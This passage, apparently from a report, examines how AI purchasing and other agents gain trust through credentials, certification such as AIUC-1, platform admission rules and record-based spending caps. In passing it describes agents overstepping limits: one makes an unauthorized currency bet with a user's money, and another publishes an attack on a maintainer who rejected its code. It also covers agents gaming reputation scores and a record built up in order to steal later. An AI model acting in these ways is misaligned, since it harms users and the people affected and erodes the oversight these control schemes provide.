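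One proposal is to attach credentials to decentralized identifiers, which an agent or its owner controls without a central authority. The simplest kind comes directly from a public key and needs no registration, which suits an agent created for one temporary task but also lets a cheat create as many identifiers as they like. Each new identifier starts without credentials, so a buyer that insists on a record can still reject it.

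### Knowing the operator instead

"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out before opening an account. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) describes them as establishing an agent's identity, authorizations and permissions. Andrew Shikiar, who leads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, makes similar demands in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants every agent to have a verifiable identity and defined limits, and every action to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority. An agent could meet all these requirements and still be very bad at its task, such as buying packaging.

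A supplier that doesn't know an agent can still get some assurance if the manufacturer operating it is reliable. A platform could check the manufacturer's company registration, confirm that the person opening the account works there, and link the agent's key to that account. If the agent causes a loss, the platform can bill the manufacturer or suspend all its agents, so the manufacturer can't avoid the consequences by launching a new agent.

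This reduces the supplier's expected loss even if nobody knows anything about the agent's past. If the supplier can expect to recover a fraction r of its losses from the operator, then:

expected loss = p × L × (1 − r)

Suppose 2% of orders from new agents go wrong, and each failure costs the supplier the full $3,000. If the supplier recovers nothing, it loses an average of $60 an order. If the agent's operator is an established manufacturer and the supplier can recover 90% of the loss, the average falls to $6. If the operator is a company with almost no assets and the supplier recovers only 10%, the average is $54, even though the identity check was accurate. The supplier should therefore check what the operator owns and whether a court could reach those assets, as well as who the operator is.

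Knowing who runs an agent doesn't by itself give a user a right to compensation; someone also has to be legally responsible. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses the money when the agent makes an unauthorized bet. Fortune says nobody currently has to pay the user back, which is probably too sweeping, since a contract or a court might make someone pay. The article reports that researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed an Agentic Risk Standard, which would use arrangements modelled on escrow and insurance.

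### Certification and insurance in 2026

Companies can now get a certificate for an agent and insure against some of its failures. The best-documented scheme is AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* identifies the company's founders as Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR.

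Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 certification requirements, which cover subjects such as sandboxes, human oversight and the handling of passwords and other secrets. The certificate is therefore partly evidence of the limits placed on an agent rather than of how it behaves.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, AIUC first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and software, then tests the agent for problems such as invented information, prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. TecnoAndroid reports that AI runs and analyses the tests, which cover about 5,000 scenarios, and people make the final check. Schellman (2026), the first authorized auditor, collects evidence and writes reports, but AIUC issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its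 tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year, according to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with two older schemes, which examine different things:

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who oversees the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | Outside accreditation bodies |
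| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body |
| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of particular agents | AIUC |

The accounting firm Aprio (2026) can certify organizations under ISO/IEC 42001 because the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited it. Under AIUC-1, AIUC accredits the auditors. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, received full accreditation after auditing the customer service company Cresta under AIUC's scrutiny.

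*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has formed a partnership with AIUC, and *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A joint product could make the audits more consistent, but it isn't an outside check of AIUC's own tests.

More unusually, AIUC offers liability cover to AI vendors and their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced the first live policy linked to the standard, for voice agents. The policy can cover risks such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. In August, Stan reported that customers of Lovable, a certified coding platform, had cover through Lloyd's of London. Stan notes that insurance gives someone a contractual duty to pay but doesn't settle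 who was legally at fault. A supplier that isn't a customer of the insured vendor would probably have to establish a claim against the vendor or the operator first.

### Do certified agents fail less?

There is little public evidence on whether certified agents fail less often at work than uncertified ones. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC claims that more than 5,000 simulations proved the product's robustness, but it doesn't give the number of failures. The announcements by Schellman, Sensiba and Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of audit software, don't compare the failure rates of certified and uncertified agents either.

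A comparison of failure rates between certified and uncertified agents would be hard to interpret, because careful vendors are more likely to seek certification. Their agents might fail less often even if certification changed nothing. A better study would follow the same agents before and after certification, or compare vendors that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed.

Insurers may be the first to have good data, since customers who can claim for a loss have a reason to report it. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AIUC would track where agents go wrong, and that insurers can require vendors to take particular precautions. But claims data leaves out losses that nobody notices or that the policy excludes.

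### How much is the issuer's word worth?

Two issuers can produce equally valid signatures after very different amounts of work. Suppose 80% of the agents that apply for a certificate are safe enough to use. A careful issuer approves 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the others. The chance that an approved agent is safe is:

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

If 80% of the agents that apply for a certificate are safe, and a careless issuer approves 99% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones, then an agent with the certificate has about an 83% chance of being safe. That is only about three percentage points higher than a buyer would estimate from knowing just that the agent had applied.

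Zeltser sees several reasons to worry about how carefully agents are vetted for AIUC-1. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with how credit rating agencies were paid by the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps vendors prepare for its tests, which probably makes their agents safer but means that AIUC judges work it helped with.

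AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. That argument is good if AIUC bears most of the losses. Suppose it earns $20,000 for certifying a bad agent that goes on to cause $100,000 in claims. If it pays all the claims, it loses $80,000 by being careless. If other insurers pay 90% of them, it makes $10,000. Stan describes AIUC as underwriting the risk, while AIUC's own announcement refers to "leading insurers" offering the policy. A buyer can therefore judge the certificate's worth better by asking what share of the claims AIUC pays. If other insurers pay most of them, those insurers have a reason to examine AIUC's work, which would also make the certificate more trustworthy.

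### When the model changes

If the developer replaces an agent's model, some of the agent's credentials lose more value than others. A Web Bot Auth signature will still verify, because the operator's key hasn't changed. A spending permission will usually still work, although the manager who signed it may have had the old model in mind. The record of past orders is still accurate, but it is weaker evidence about the next order. The test result loses the most value, because nobody has tested the new combination of model, instructions and tools.

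If tests are quarterly, a new model introduced at a random time will run for about 45 days on average before the next test, and for up to three months. At ten orders a day, the manufacturer would place around 450 orders in those 45 days with an agent untested in its current form, and the certificate would look the same. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. These checks are especially important because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor can decide what the certificate applies to.

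An issuer could instead list the exact model version in the credential, along with fingerprints of the instructions and tools, and cancel it when any of them changes. The instructions belong on the list because they can greatly change an agent's conduct, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did. But this rule would cancel the credential even when someone corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. An outside seller also usually can't see which model or instructions an agent is using, so the issuer would have to monitor the agent or rely on the vendor to report changes, and a vendor that expects to lose its credential has a reason not to report them.

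An insurer could require vendors to report changes and refuse claims when they don't. That would give vendors a strong reason to be honest, but it could leave a customer without cover just after an update, when failures may be more likely. Before relying on the insurance, the manufacturer should check whether its cover continues if the vendor changes the model without reporting it.

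## How do platforms treat agents with and without histories?

Most platforms decide whether to admit an agent by checking who runs it and how it identifies itself. Few publish rules that give an agent more freedom because it has done good work. The main exceptions are places where people reviewed strangers' work before AI agents arrived, such as Wikipedia, bug-bounty sites and open-source software projects.

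Suppose the small manufacturer replaces its vendor's purchasing agent with one it built itself. The old agent had placed thousands of orders for many companies, and the new one has placed none. The card networks and most websites give this difference less weight than whether each agent is registered.

### Getting approval from Visa

In Visa's program for agent payments, Visa Intelligent Commerce, an approved agent pays with a token instead of the customer's card number. According to Visa, a company can join directly with a single agent under its own brand, or go through an "agent enabler", a company that connects many smaller providers. To register a provider, an enabler must submit the provider's legal name, website, city, country and contact email, along with either a tax or business number or details of the provider's relationship with a bank that processes card payments. The form does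 not require any information about the agent's past orders.

The agent then has to pass through three environments, and Visa must approve each move. It starts in a sandbox with test data, then enters a certification stage where Visa checks that the integration meets its requirements, and finally handles real payments. It also needs an entry in Visa's agent registry so that Visa can check its signatures. These steps show that the agent can connect and pay securely, but not that it buys the right product.

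An operator that Visa had removed would have to repeat this process to return. Connecting to the sandbox takes about ten business days. This delay alone would deter very little, since a two-week absence cost only $199 in the earlier example of a firm that earned $100 a week. Having to set up a new company is a bigger obstacle. A company can register again with the same business identifier, which should help Visa connect its new agent to its old ones.

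Visa has published more about its approval process than about the standard an agent must meet. When it launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, its head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, told VentureBeat that approved agents meet Visa's "standards for trust and reliability", but he didn't detail the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes. It has a public rulebook on how shops can recognize an approved agent, and in April 2026 it released a further framework for automated buying and selling, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). A developer can find out what to submit and which programs to join, but the public onboarding guide doesn't give a failure rate at which Visa would reject an agent.

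A shop doesn't learn much about an approved agent's past either. Visa (2025) lists three kinds of information that the agent can pass to a shop: what it intends to do, whether the customer already has an account there, and optional payment details. None of these shows how many orders the agent has placed before.

In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced Agent Score, a product that rates shops' websites by how easily agents can use them. Despite its name, it is not a reputation system for agents. Visa also announced a directory of verified agents and merchants. The directory identifies legitimate agents and merchants but doesn't rank agents by quality.

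Another part of the announcement comes closer to using a track record. Visa plans to evaluate each payment token throughout its life, using its "behavioral history" and how it was first issued, and to signal to the customer's bank how far to trust each payment. Since a provider obtains a token for a particular customer's card, this could capture something about how one agent has behaved for one customer. Visa says this will help banks refuse fewer legitimate payments, and doesn't mention raising an agent's spending limit. But banks might decline more payments from an agent whose payment pattern is unusual. Birwadker told PYMNTS (*Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*) that agents will need "some form of continuous validation", which suggests that Visa expects to rely more on conduct in future.

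### Registered and unregistered shoppers at Mastercard

Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, describes four things card networks check before certifying an agent. The agent has to confirm the customer's identity and get their permission, use tokens instead of raw card numbers, record accurately what the customer asked for, and follow privacy rules. The third check comes closest to testing how well the agent does its job, because an agent that turned "ten boxes" into "ten cases" should fail it. But Mastercard's description doesn't specify a number of test purchases or an acceptable error rate.

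In May 2026, Mastercard's *Quick Start Guide* for its Agent Pay service was an unfinished template that didn't list the entry requirements. The "Onboarding Requirements" section still contained an instruction for the writer to outline them, and elsewhere the guide described a service for retrieving data about pets. It mentioned company eligibility and legal compliance only as examples of what a service might require.

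Once an agent passes certification, the network adds it to a registry that shops can check. Fourez (2025) wrote in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* that Mastercard verifies agents before they may transact on its network, and that shops can admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic". In a later guide for shops, Mastercard is more lenient towards newcomers. It expects some customers to use open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which are not registered with any card network, and advises shops not to block an agent only because it is unregistered. It recommends that shops instead apply the security checks they use for any online card payment.

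A simple calculation supports this advice. Suppose a shop makes $10 of profit on an $84 order of gloves and loses the $74 it paid for them if the order is fraudulent. If 3% of orders from unregistered agents are fraudulent, the average profit is:

0.97 × $10 − 0.03 × $74 = $7.48

The shop still makes money on these orders unless more than about 12% are fraudulent. It would do better to reduce fraud with ordinary checks than to refuse all such orders. For a $3,000 compressor with a $100 profit, the break-even rate is about 3.3%, so the shop would have more reason to insist on registration.

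The guide recommends three levels of trust. An agent with a valid signature gets full access, one that the shop recognizes in some other way gets access with monitoring, and unknown automation gets the same treatment as ordinary bots. This puts the manufacturer's new agent at the lowest level, however carefully the manufacturer tested it. If the shop usually blocks bots, the agent may never reach the checkout, despite the advice not to exclude agents just for being unregistered.

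The middle level is also easy to abuse. A shop can recognize a known agent by its "User-Agent" string, the name a program gives to a website, but other programs can easily copy it. Unless the shop also checks how visitors behave, a hostile bot using a popular agent's name could get better treatment than an honest new agent using its own.

A shop that copied the guide's instructions without testing them could also turn away registered agents that Mastercard had approved. The guide tells shops to block a request if its signature is valid for longer than eight minutes, but its own sample request from a Mastercard agent has a signature that lasts an hour. Its sample code also accepts only the two labels that Visa's agents use, so it would reject an agent using Mastercard's label.

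Registration can also affect who pays for a mistake. According to Mastercard's guide, American Express covers its cardholders for losses caused by a registered agent's error. Someone who buys the wrong toner through an unregistered agent would have to seek a refund elsewhere, even if that agent makes fewer mistakes than registered ones.

The customer decides how much an agent may spend, and the agent's record does not set the limit. Fourez told FinAi News that the permissions a consumer sets guide each payment. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* describes a similar arrangement in which a business approves a plan and sets a spending limit before the agent starts. The manufacturer could choose to raise this limit after 1,000 good orders, but the limit would not rise automatically.

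### Getting past a website's bot filter

An agent may have to get past Cloudflare's filters before it can see a price. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires any bot joining its list to identify itself honestly, for example through a Web Bot Auth signature or a published list of network addresses. The bot must also be non-abusive, which means following each website's instructions for automated visitors, keeping its request rate reasonable, and having no observed history of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

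The second requirement does take conduct into account, but it is much easier for a newcomer to meet. Cloudflare's policy doesn't state a minimum amount of traffic, so an agent can apply with very little history. Suppose a bot breaks the rules on one visit in 1,000, and Cloudflare notices half of these violations. Cloudflare would have a 5% chance of noticing at least one violation in 100 visits, and a 99% chance in 10,000. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence of good conduct for an old bot than for a new one, although both meet the requirement.

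Cloudflare reviews each application, and the applicant can follow its progress online but has to contact customer support to learn why it was rejected. The rules on removal are more specific. Cloudflare can remove a service if its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, if it adds network addresses without telling Cloudflare, if it leaves a security flaw unpatched, or if an attacker takes over its addresses. Removal is reasonable in the last case even if the operator did nothing wrong, because websites can no longer tell who is sending the requests.

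Many agents run under an operator's listing that thousands of users share. Cloudflare calls such an operator an intermediary and warns that a website may trust the operator without trusting everyone who uses its service. Suppose a browsing service has 9,900 honest customers who send ten requests each and 100 abusive customers who send 1,000 each. About half of its requests would be abusive, even though 99% of its customers are honest. A single reputation for the whole service would be unfair to the honest customers and too generous to the abusive ones. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the customer behind each request so that websites can tell customers apart.

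A customer of such a service can sometimes earn separate recognition. Lee explained in *The age of agents* (August 2025) that Cloudflare's own browsing service, Browser Rendering, didn't qualify as a verified bot because outside customers direct it. A security scanner built on that service did qualify, because it has one owner and its own signature. The manufacturer could likewise give its agent its own signature instead of sharing one with the service's other customers. Cloudflare also created a new class for user-directed agents, and the first it recognized were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

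A website may block even a verified agent if it doesn't want that kind of visitor. Cloudflare's *Changelog* announced new defaults for domains that join from 15 September 2026. On pages that display ads, the defaults block agents acting for users and bots that collect training data, but still allow search engines. They depend on the purpose of the visit, not the agent's past behaviour, and the website's owner can change them. A glove shop's product pages may not carry any ads, so the defaults would probably affect the manufacturer's agent more when it looks for product reviews than when it visits the shop.

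### Does registration carry over?

PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* describes Cloudflare's plan for a rule that website owners could turn on to let agents registered with either card network bypass their other bot protections. One approval could then give an honest agent access to many shops. A mistake by the card network would also do more harm, because a bad agent could get into every shop that used the rule.

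In this case, the agent's registration carries over rather than a record of its past work. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, points out that registration with a card network doesn't by itself provide portable, legally recognized proof of whom an agent represents or what that person has authorized. The agent's card registration might not help if the manufacturer wanted to pay by bank transfer. Birch also warns that the chain of authority behind a credential may begin with a shell company.

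### Contributing code

GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code, prohibits agents and other automated programs from registering their own accounts. Under its terms of service, a person can set up a "machine account" for automated tasks but remains responsible for what it does. The terms also limit each person to one free machine account, which makes it a little harder to abandon an account with a bad reputation and start again.

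GitHub treats newcomers to a project differently. By default, when someone proposes a change to a public project for the first time, a maintainer (one of the people who look after the project) must approve any automated tests before they run, because a malicious change could misuse the computers that run them. After the project has accepted one contribution from an account, tests on that account's changes start without approval. The rule applies whether a human or an agent wrote the code.

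However, one accepted change is very little evidence that a contributor can be trusted. GitHub's documentation warns that a malicious user could qualify by correcting a typo. Their next contribution might contain an attack, just as an agent might behave well on small orders and then steal from a large one. Maintainers can choose a stricter setting that requires approval every time for anyone outside the project.

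GitHub launched its own coding agent in May 2025 with stricter limits. The agent could write only to branches it had created, which are separate copies of the code, and the person who assigned it a task couldn't also give the required approval for the result. These limits didn't loosen after a run of good work. That made sense for an agent with thousands of users, because success in one project is fairly weak evidence of success in the next, and a bad change would have been much easier to reject before it became part of the product than to fix afterward.

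Individual projects often set their own rules. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, so even an agent with an excellent record elsewhere can't contribute there. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a change from an AI agent. The code may have been good, but the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions and had set that task aside for new human contributors. The agent then published a post attacking Shambaugh.

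A few maintainers are trying to let contributors carry their good standing from one project to another. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses it can refuse contributions from anyone a trusted member hasn't vouched for, and projects can share their lists. Vouching works better than counting anonymous ratings because the project knows who made the recommendation, but a newcomer still has to persuade someone to be the first to vouch for them.

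### Finding security flaws

Bug-bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws in their software, make more use of records than the card networks do. HackerOne, one of the largest, keeps a record for each account based on whether its past reports were valid. A company can choose to accept reports only from accounts with a good enough record, but HackerOne lets newcomers submit a limited number of trial reports to such companies. These trials let a new account earn a record without allowing it to send hundreds of bad reports.

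In June 2025, an AI system made by the security company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW said the system found the flaws automatically, but the company's staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. The ranking is therefore good evidence of how the system performs with human reviewers, but weaker evidence of what it would submit alone, because the record leaves out the false reports that the staff caught.

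Some projects have stopped paying for security reports because so many are worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its bounty program in January 2026 after receiving too many poor reports, many of them written by AI. He had estimated that only about 5% of the reports in 2025 described real vulnerabilities. At that rate, a volunteer who spends half an hour on each report works ten hours for every real vulnerability. The main problem is that each newcomer takes up some of the reviewers' time, and an agent can submit another report with almost no effort. A spending cap wouldn't help with that, because it only limits the money at risk.

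The same project has benefited from AI when someone checked the results. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl's developers a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools, which led them to fix dozens of bugs. A maintainer with limited time may find it more useful to know that a careful person has already read a report than to know which model wrote it.

### Trial edits on Wikipedia

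English Wikipedia is an older example of admission based on observed work. Volunteers have run bots there for more than two decades to do jobs such as repairing links and reverting vandalism. Before a bot can edit articles, its operator has to describe the task in an application to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers. Other editors can comment on the request.

If the task looks useful, the group usually approves a short trial, often of about 50 edits. The operator runs the bot, and group members and other editors review the results. They may ask for corrections and another trial, or approve the bot for full-scale use. Without approval, a bot can generally edit only its operator's own pages, where mistakes do little harm.

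By the rule of three, 50 edits without a failure show only that the bot probably fails on fewer than 6% of similar edits. That guarantee would be very poor for payments but is more reasonable for Wikipedia, where every edit is public, anyone can undo it, and an administrator can block a malfunctioning bot at once. The reviewers also check individual edits, which can reveal a flaw in the bot's method even if most results happen to be right.

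Approval covers a particular task. A record of repairing 100,000 links doesn't entitle a bot to start rewriting biographies, and its operator would have to apply again. Other language editions make their own decisions, so approval doesn't automatically carry over to them.

The process suits a traditional bot that applies the same rule thousands of times. An agent built on a language model may handle two similar articles differently, so 50 good edits may be weaker evidence that the next 50 will be good. Such an agent would probably need a longer trial and more checks afterwards.

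### Access to a model's hacking skills

AI developers also have to decide which customers can use their models for security work, because the same skills can help an attacker. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who verify their identity face fewer obstacles when using the models for defensive work, and companies can request this access for whole teams. Verified customers still can't use the models for harmful purposes such as stealing data or attacking systems without permission.

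This program assesses the customer rather than the agent. OpenAI tests its own models before release, but a security company may combine a model with new instructions and tools. Verifying an employee's identity doesn't show how well that combination stays within its limits, and a trustworthy customer could still build an agent that attacks the wrong server. Checking the customer is more useful against deliberate misuse, because a criminal would have to pass the identity check or steal an account that had passed it.

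OpenAI has also used identity checks to make new accounts harder to obtain. In 2025, it began requiring customers to verify their organization with a government-issued ID to use some advanced models, and one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This is close to Friedman and Resnick's idea of giving each participant a single lasting name, although it restricts the customer rather than each agent.

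In 2025, OpenAI let customers make more requests as they spent more and as more time passed since their first payment. This payment history is a sign of a real, paying customer, but it doesn't show whether the customer's agents were any good. An agent that wastes requests can reach a higher limit sooner than an efficient one.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the platforms' published rules. A platform with no published rule in the table may still use an agent's history privately, for example to detect fraud.

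| Platform | What it checks at entry | What a newcomer may do | Does good work widen the agent's limits? | How the agent can lose its standing | Does its standing count elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | The company, its security and its technical setup | Test without real payments | No published rule; the customer approves purchases | The onboarding guide gives no grounds | At shops that use Visa's directory |
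| Mastercard | Customer identity and permission, card security, accurate instructions, privacy | Shop unregistered, if the shop allows it | No published rule; the customer sets limits | The *Quick Start Guide* gives no grounds | At shops that use Mastercard's registry |
| Cloudflare | Honest identification and no observed abuse | Apply for verification, and visit sites that admit it | No; each site chooses which kinds of visitor to admit | Breaking the policy or losing control of its addresses | On other sites that use Cloudflare |
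| GitHub | A person who is responsible for the account | Propose changes, with tests waiting for approval | Yes, but only slightly, after one accepted change | A project blocks it or GitHub suspends it | Only if projects share their lists |
| HackerOne | The account and, for some companies, its record | Submit a few trial reports to companies that require a record | Yes, it can report to more companies | Invalid reports or a ban | With other companies on HackerOne |
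| English Wikipedia | The operator, the task and usually a trial | Edit its operator's own pages | Yes, a good trial leads to full approval for that task | An administrator blocks it or the group withdraws approval | Not automatically |
| OpenAI's cyber program | The customer's identity and purpose | Use the model with more restrictions | No published rule for the agent's record | Misuse by the customer | No |

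### Why records count in some places

The card networks, Cloudflare and OpenAI mainly vet operators and identities, at least in their published rules. This is a sensible place to start because a new agent has no record to check, while its operator may have a registered business, a bank account and something to lose.

HackerOne and Wikipedia can use track records more easily than card networks can, because someone already inspects the work. On HackerOne, a company has to decide whether a reported flaw is real before paying for it, and Wikipedia's editors can see what a bot changed. A card network can't tell whether a $99 order of gloves was a good purchase. It may learn about disputed payments, but most bad purchases are never disputed. If Visa or Mastercard ranked agents by disputes alone, an agent that routinely overpaid could rank highly.

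Relying on the operator also means that a careful start-up with a well-tested agent may wait for approval while a large company's mediocre agent gets it immediately. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Visa's vetting could favour large technology companies, but reported no evidence that it had. The public rules don't let a start-up compensate for its small size by showing that its agent fails less often.

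Even the platforms that use records usually attach them to an account or a task rather than to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. Companies on HackerOne see an account's history, but its owner may have recently changed the model. On GitHub, one accepted change can let an account's later tests run automatically, even if a person wrote that change and a newly installed agent writes the next one.

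## How can an agent's limits be tied to its record?

An operator can start an agent under tight limits, raise them as evidence of its reliability grows, and lower them after failures. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. In their framework, agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of each transaction, while agents with good reputations work with minimal intervention. Routine, reversible work would need only a standing permission. For high-stakes work, such as controlling critical infrastructure, even a trusted agent would get access only for the length of a task, and sometimes only after a person approved it. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, the system would immediately cancel its permissions and any it had passed on to other agents. The framework is a proposal, and it doesn't specify how much authority an agent should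 get for a given record.

### A cap that grows with the record

The manufacturer can work out a figure by turning the formula for expected loss around. It decides how much it is willing to lose on an average order, then divides by the upper bound on the agent's failure rate:

cap = tolerated loss per order / upper bound on p

If it tolerates $3 an order, the rule of three gives these caps:

| Record | Upper bound on p | Cap per order |
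|---|---|---|
| No orders | 100% | $3 |
| 100 orders, no failures | 3% | $100 |
| 1,000 orders, no failures | 0.3% | $1,000 |
| 1,000 orders, one failure | 0.47% | about $630 |
| 1,000 orders, two failures | 0.63% | about $480 |

At this tolerance, each clean order adds about $1 to the cap. One failure in 1,000 orders lowers the cap by $370, and the agent then needs about 580 more clean orders to get back to $1,000, which takes two months at ten orders a day.

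The rule is cautious in treating every failure as a loss of the full cap, but it lets small orders count fully toward a cap for large ones. The company could instead count only orders at least half as large as the proposed cap. An agent with a $100 cap can't place the $500 orders it would need to qualify for a $1,000 cap, but it can propose them for a clerk to check before any money moves. These proposals are evidence about large orders, as long as the company counts rejected ones as failures.

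The company also has to decide how much of the agent's record to count. If each failure restarts the count, a bad agent will eventually have a long clean run by chance. An agent that fails on 3% of orders has only a 5% chance of completing its first 100 without a failure, but it will have a clean run of 100 after about 670 orders on average. Counting the whole record prevents this but makes the cap slow to respond to a decline. Suppose the agent's failure rate rises to 2% after 1,000 clean orders, and it fails twice in the next 100. The full record still supports a cap of about $520, although a 2% failure rate justifies only $150. The latest 100 orders alone would support about $48. A window of 100 orders shows a decline sooner, but it can never justify a cap above $100.

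### Cheap orders and one expensive theft

This rule treats failures as accidents, so a dishonest operator can exploit it. Suppose another firm runs the purchasing agent and handles the manufacturer's money. It could complete small orders honestly until the cap was worth stealing. Since each clean order adds $1 to the cap, the plan is profitable if the firm loses less than $1 on each honest order. If it loses 20 cents on each, 1,000 orders cost it $200 and let it steal $1,000. If small orders are profitable, building the record costs the firm nothing. It could also steal from 50 customers on the same day if they all relied on the same public record. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a milder problem, in which an agent improves its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

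More small orders don't solve this, because they show that the agent is competent but not what its operator will do when theft becomes worthwhile. The cap therefore needs a second limit, based on what the operator would lose by stealing. In the earlier example, a firm that earned $100 a week and could return under a new name after ten weeks would lose $956. If 3,000 clean orders justified a $3,000 cap, the firm would need to deposit the remaining $2,044 so that it gained nothing by stealing. Those figures assume a single customer. With 50 customers and no deposit, the $956 would deter theft only if the firm could take less than $20 from each. One customer usually can't see how much the others have at risk, but a platform that serves all of them could add up the total.

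Neither ceiling deters hijackers, so even an excellent record is a poor reason to remove the cap altogether.

### Promoting slowly and demoting quickly

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more complete system. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and the design uses its products. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score determines what the agent may do:

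| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Also execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks only afterward |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to keep its score at least five points above the next tier's lower boundary for a full window of actions. It moves down as soon as its score falls below its current tier, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the system detects a prompt injection. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from constantly switching tiers.

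Software outside the agent enforces the permissions for the agent's tier and hides the tools that tier doesn't allow. The system also adds test cases with known correct answers to the agent's real work. If people reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. When one agent delegates to another, the lower of their two tiers applies, so an agent on probation can't get around its limits by asking a trusted one for help.

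The score is the weak point. If the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 15% of its tasks wrong but is otherwise perfect scores 96.25, just enough for full access. A short window of fifty clean actions is also a weak basis for full access to a bank account, since it would justify only a $50 cap under the manufacturer's rule. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template and gives no results from companies that have used them.

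Quick demotion can also fail if the system watches for the wrong signal. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that raised an agent's authority by one level after three good readings in a row, and lowered it at once if its readiness score fell by more than 0.10 in a single step. They compared this with a rule that needed three readings in either direction. Each of the 100 simulated runs included a 20-step period of poor performance:

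| How performance declined | Steps with too much authority, quick-demotion rule | Steps with too much authority, three-reading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Gradually, over 5 to 20 steps | 15.9–18.9 | About 10 |

The quick rule usually missed gradual declines because no single step was large enough to trigger it. A system that compares the score with a fixed boundary, as AWS does, avoids this flaw. The flaw follows directly from the rule, but Shihab and colleagues used artificial signals instead of a real agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work.

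Some designs give an agent a separate level for each kind of work. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess potential customers on its own but only draft its side of a contract negotiation. The paper doesn't specify how an agent's results should change its level. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires both evidence and a person's approval for each promotion, but lowers a level automatically when quality drops. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) demotes a network-repair agent only for the type of incident it keeps getting wrong. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would also demote an agent if a model upgrade made its results worse. As with separate records, the evidence behind each separate level is more relevant to the work but comes from fewer results.

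### A spending limit based on a trust score

Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, applies the idea directly to spending. The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard, and its expiry date was 26 September 2026. It proposes these levels:

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait before promotion |
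|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Top level |

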